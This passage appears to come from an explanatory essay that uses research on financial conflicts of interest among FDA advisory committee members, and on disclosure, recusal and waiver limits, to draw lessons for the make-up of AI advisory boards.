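An odds ratio of 1.49 raises a 50% chance to about 60%. Members with financial ties to both sides did not vote in a detectably different way from members with no ties, and those who had taken honoraria from both sides were less likely to favour the sponsor.

The first two groups might lean equally, because their margins of error overlap heavily. Based on the p-values, the range is from just over 1 to about 2.1 for members tied only to the sponsor, and from about 0.8 to 1.8 for members tied to both. The estimate for the sponsor's own advisers is also imprecise, with a range of roughly 1.6 to 15, but even the low end is a real lean.

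### Ten conflicted members on a panel of 22

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has since said that a tie to the sponsor raised the chance of a favourable vote by about 10 percentage points, AJMC reports. She said the chance rose from 50% to 85% for members who advised the sponsor or had an ownership stake. Both figures roughly fit her odds ratios.

Suppose a panel has 22 members, the original size of Mayorkas's board, and ten have a financial tie only to the company whose drug is under review. Each of those ten has a 60% chance of voting yes, and each of the other 12 has a 50% chance. The expected number of yes votes is 10 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.5 = 12. Without the financial ties it would be 22 × 0.5 = 11, so the ten conflicted members together add one yes vote on average.

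That vote matters more than it seems to, because this panel is evenly divided. The last column below assumes that members vote independently.

| Ties of the ten members | Chance that each votes yes | Expected yes votes | Chance of a majority (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11 | 42% |
| Financial tie to the sponsor only | 60% | 12 | 59% |
| Adviser to the sponsor, or part-owner | 85% | 14.5 | 93% |

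The same ties would hardly affect the result on a panel that already leaned one way. If members without ties had an 80% chance of voting yes, an odds ratio of 1.49 for the other ten would add only about half a vote to a majority that was almost certain anyway. This helps to explain why Lurie and colleagues found no reversed results, since 34 of their 76 votes were unanimous. Ten is also a high number of members with conflicts. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of members had a conflict, which would be about three people on this panel.

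Members with conflicts of interest sometimes decide close votes. When a cancer panel reviewed three immunotherapies, members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the drugs' contested uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for other members. One of the panel's six decisions would have been different without the members who had waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

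### Bias and expertise come together

None of this shows that a vote for the sponsor was wrong. Drug companies have good reason to hire people who know the field, so a member with ties may also be a better judge of the evidence.

Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to separate members' skill from their bias. They collected data on members' degrees, publications, research grants and industry ties, and built a statistical model that estimates both skill and bias from how members voted. Members with industry ties were more likely to support a drug, but they were also more skilled. Removing the ties would have changed the chance of a favourable vote only slightly.

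The answer also depends on what counts as a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but members with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to. A member's expertise and other characteristics explained votes better than conflicts did.

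Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on committee members' votes mixed. Their clearest result was that public speakers at the meetings, who are not committee members, were consistently more likely to favour the drug if they had financial conflicts, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

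The same problem can affect members who are there to represent the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies. A civil-society member of an AI board could have the same problem if technology companies fund their organisation.

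### Why an AI board may be different

In Pham-Kanter's results, members with ties on both sides showed no detectable lean; a scientist paid by two competing drug companies has little reason to prefer either one's drug. This doesn't necessarily favour boards with several rival AI vendors, because rivals can still share an interest, as the members of Trump's science council do on mandatory testing and legal liability. An investor with shares in every large AI company, for example, has an obvious reason to prefer light rules for all of them.

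The ties are also of a different kind. Around the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded advisers with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Only 19% of the consulting arrangements that members and voting consultants disclosed in detail were worth more than $10,000. Each committee typically had a nonvoting industry representative, whom Lurie and colleagues left out of the analysis. None of the voters in these studies is really comparable to Jensen Huang, whose fortune is in Nvidia shares.

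The effect might therefore be stronger on an AI board, and the large estimate for sponsors' own advisers supports this. But the other members already know whom Huang works for, so they can discount what he says about chips more easily than they could discount the advice of a professor with an undisclosed consulting contract.

AI boards mostly discuss general issues, and the FDA's general meetings had more conflicts and less disclosure than its meetings about specific products. Members and voting consultants declared conflicts in 34% of their appearances at general meetings and 23% at product meetings. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts at general meetings, compared with 14% at product meetings. Lurie and colleagues analyzed voting only at product meetings, so they had less evidence on whether conflicts affected the advice given at general meetings, which most resemble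 those of an AI board.

The arithmetic above is even harder to apply to boards that work by consensus. A member of a drug panel has one vote out of 22, but a member of a board that wants unanimous support can hold out until someone rewrites a sentence. That may give one determined vendor more influence than ten votes would, though it gives a determined civil rights lawyer the same power. Counting final positions would miss the influence of both, because everyone would end up in favour.

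### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

In January 2002, the FDA began asking for more detailed disclosure at product meetings. Members and consultants nearly always complied, disclosing the type, the dollar range and whether the sponsor or a competitor was involved for at least 94% of conflicts. But the share of people with conflicts hardly changed, and neither did recusals. The new policy didn't require members to name the competitor, and the proportion who named it fell from 54% to 1%.

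Lurie and colleagues did not test whether hearing about a conflict changed how anyone voted. They requested the underlying disclosure forms under the Freedom of Information Act, but the FDA refused. The government later did much the same when it withheld the contents of Eric Schmidt's form from EPIC.

Committee members recused themselves in only 1% of their appearances, and the transcripts gave a reason for just four of the 22 recusals. Recusal can also remove expertise that a committee needs. A panel assessing whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart met without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

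Congress went further in 2007 and limited waivers to 13% of participating members a year, according to the website Policy & Medicine. If the FDA had applied that limit to each panel, the panel of 22 could have had at most two members with waivers, and their ties to the sponsor would have added a fifth of a vote instead of a whole one. Several of the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed suggest that conflicts of interest among members declined after the law passed. There was no similar trend among public speakers, whom the limit did not cover.

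Cooper and Golec found that the law, by effectively excluding members with conflicts, also sharply reduced the committees' average expertise. Votes for approval then rose, though they should have fallen if conflicted members had been favoring approval. Perhaps less expert members found it harder to spot weaknesses in a company's evidence.

Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* described recruiting advisory committee members as a persistent challenge for the FDA, especially in the five years after the rules tightened. Congress relaxed the rules in 2012. In a later survey about reform, one idea from current and former members was to allow experts with conflicts to serve, according to HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. These members know the problem well, though some of them presumably stood to benefit from the change.

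How hard it is to exclude experts with financial ties depends on the field. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 drug committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, and took this as a sign that largely independent panels are possible with enough effort. But the rate ranged from 10% on the reproductive health drugs committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. Frontier AI, where independent experts are scarce, probably resembles anaesthetics. Excluding everyone with a tie would be easier on a board that advises on how hospitals or power companies use AI.

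Another option is to change how members express their views. Sean Tunis, a former Medicare official, told the conference covered by AJMC that experts on Medicare's own advisory committee would raise doubts about a treatment in private, but almost none would do so at a microphone. The committee switched from yes-or-no questions to rating the evidence on a scale, which made criticism less final. Some FDA officials have wanted to drop votes altogether. Peter Lurie, who led the 2006 study, argued against this in testimony published by CSPI (2024), a consumer group, even though he called the link he had found between conflicts and votes "small". His study needed recorded votes to measure that link.

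Rules on financial ties don't stop an official from picking advisers for their opinions, since those advisers might own no shares and need no waiver. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) said that by December 2025 the FDA had cancelled nearly all its advisory committee meetings and convened ad hoc panels instead. The expert thought these panels had apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on subjects that the administration cared about.
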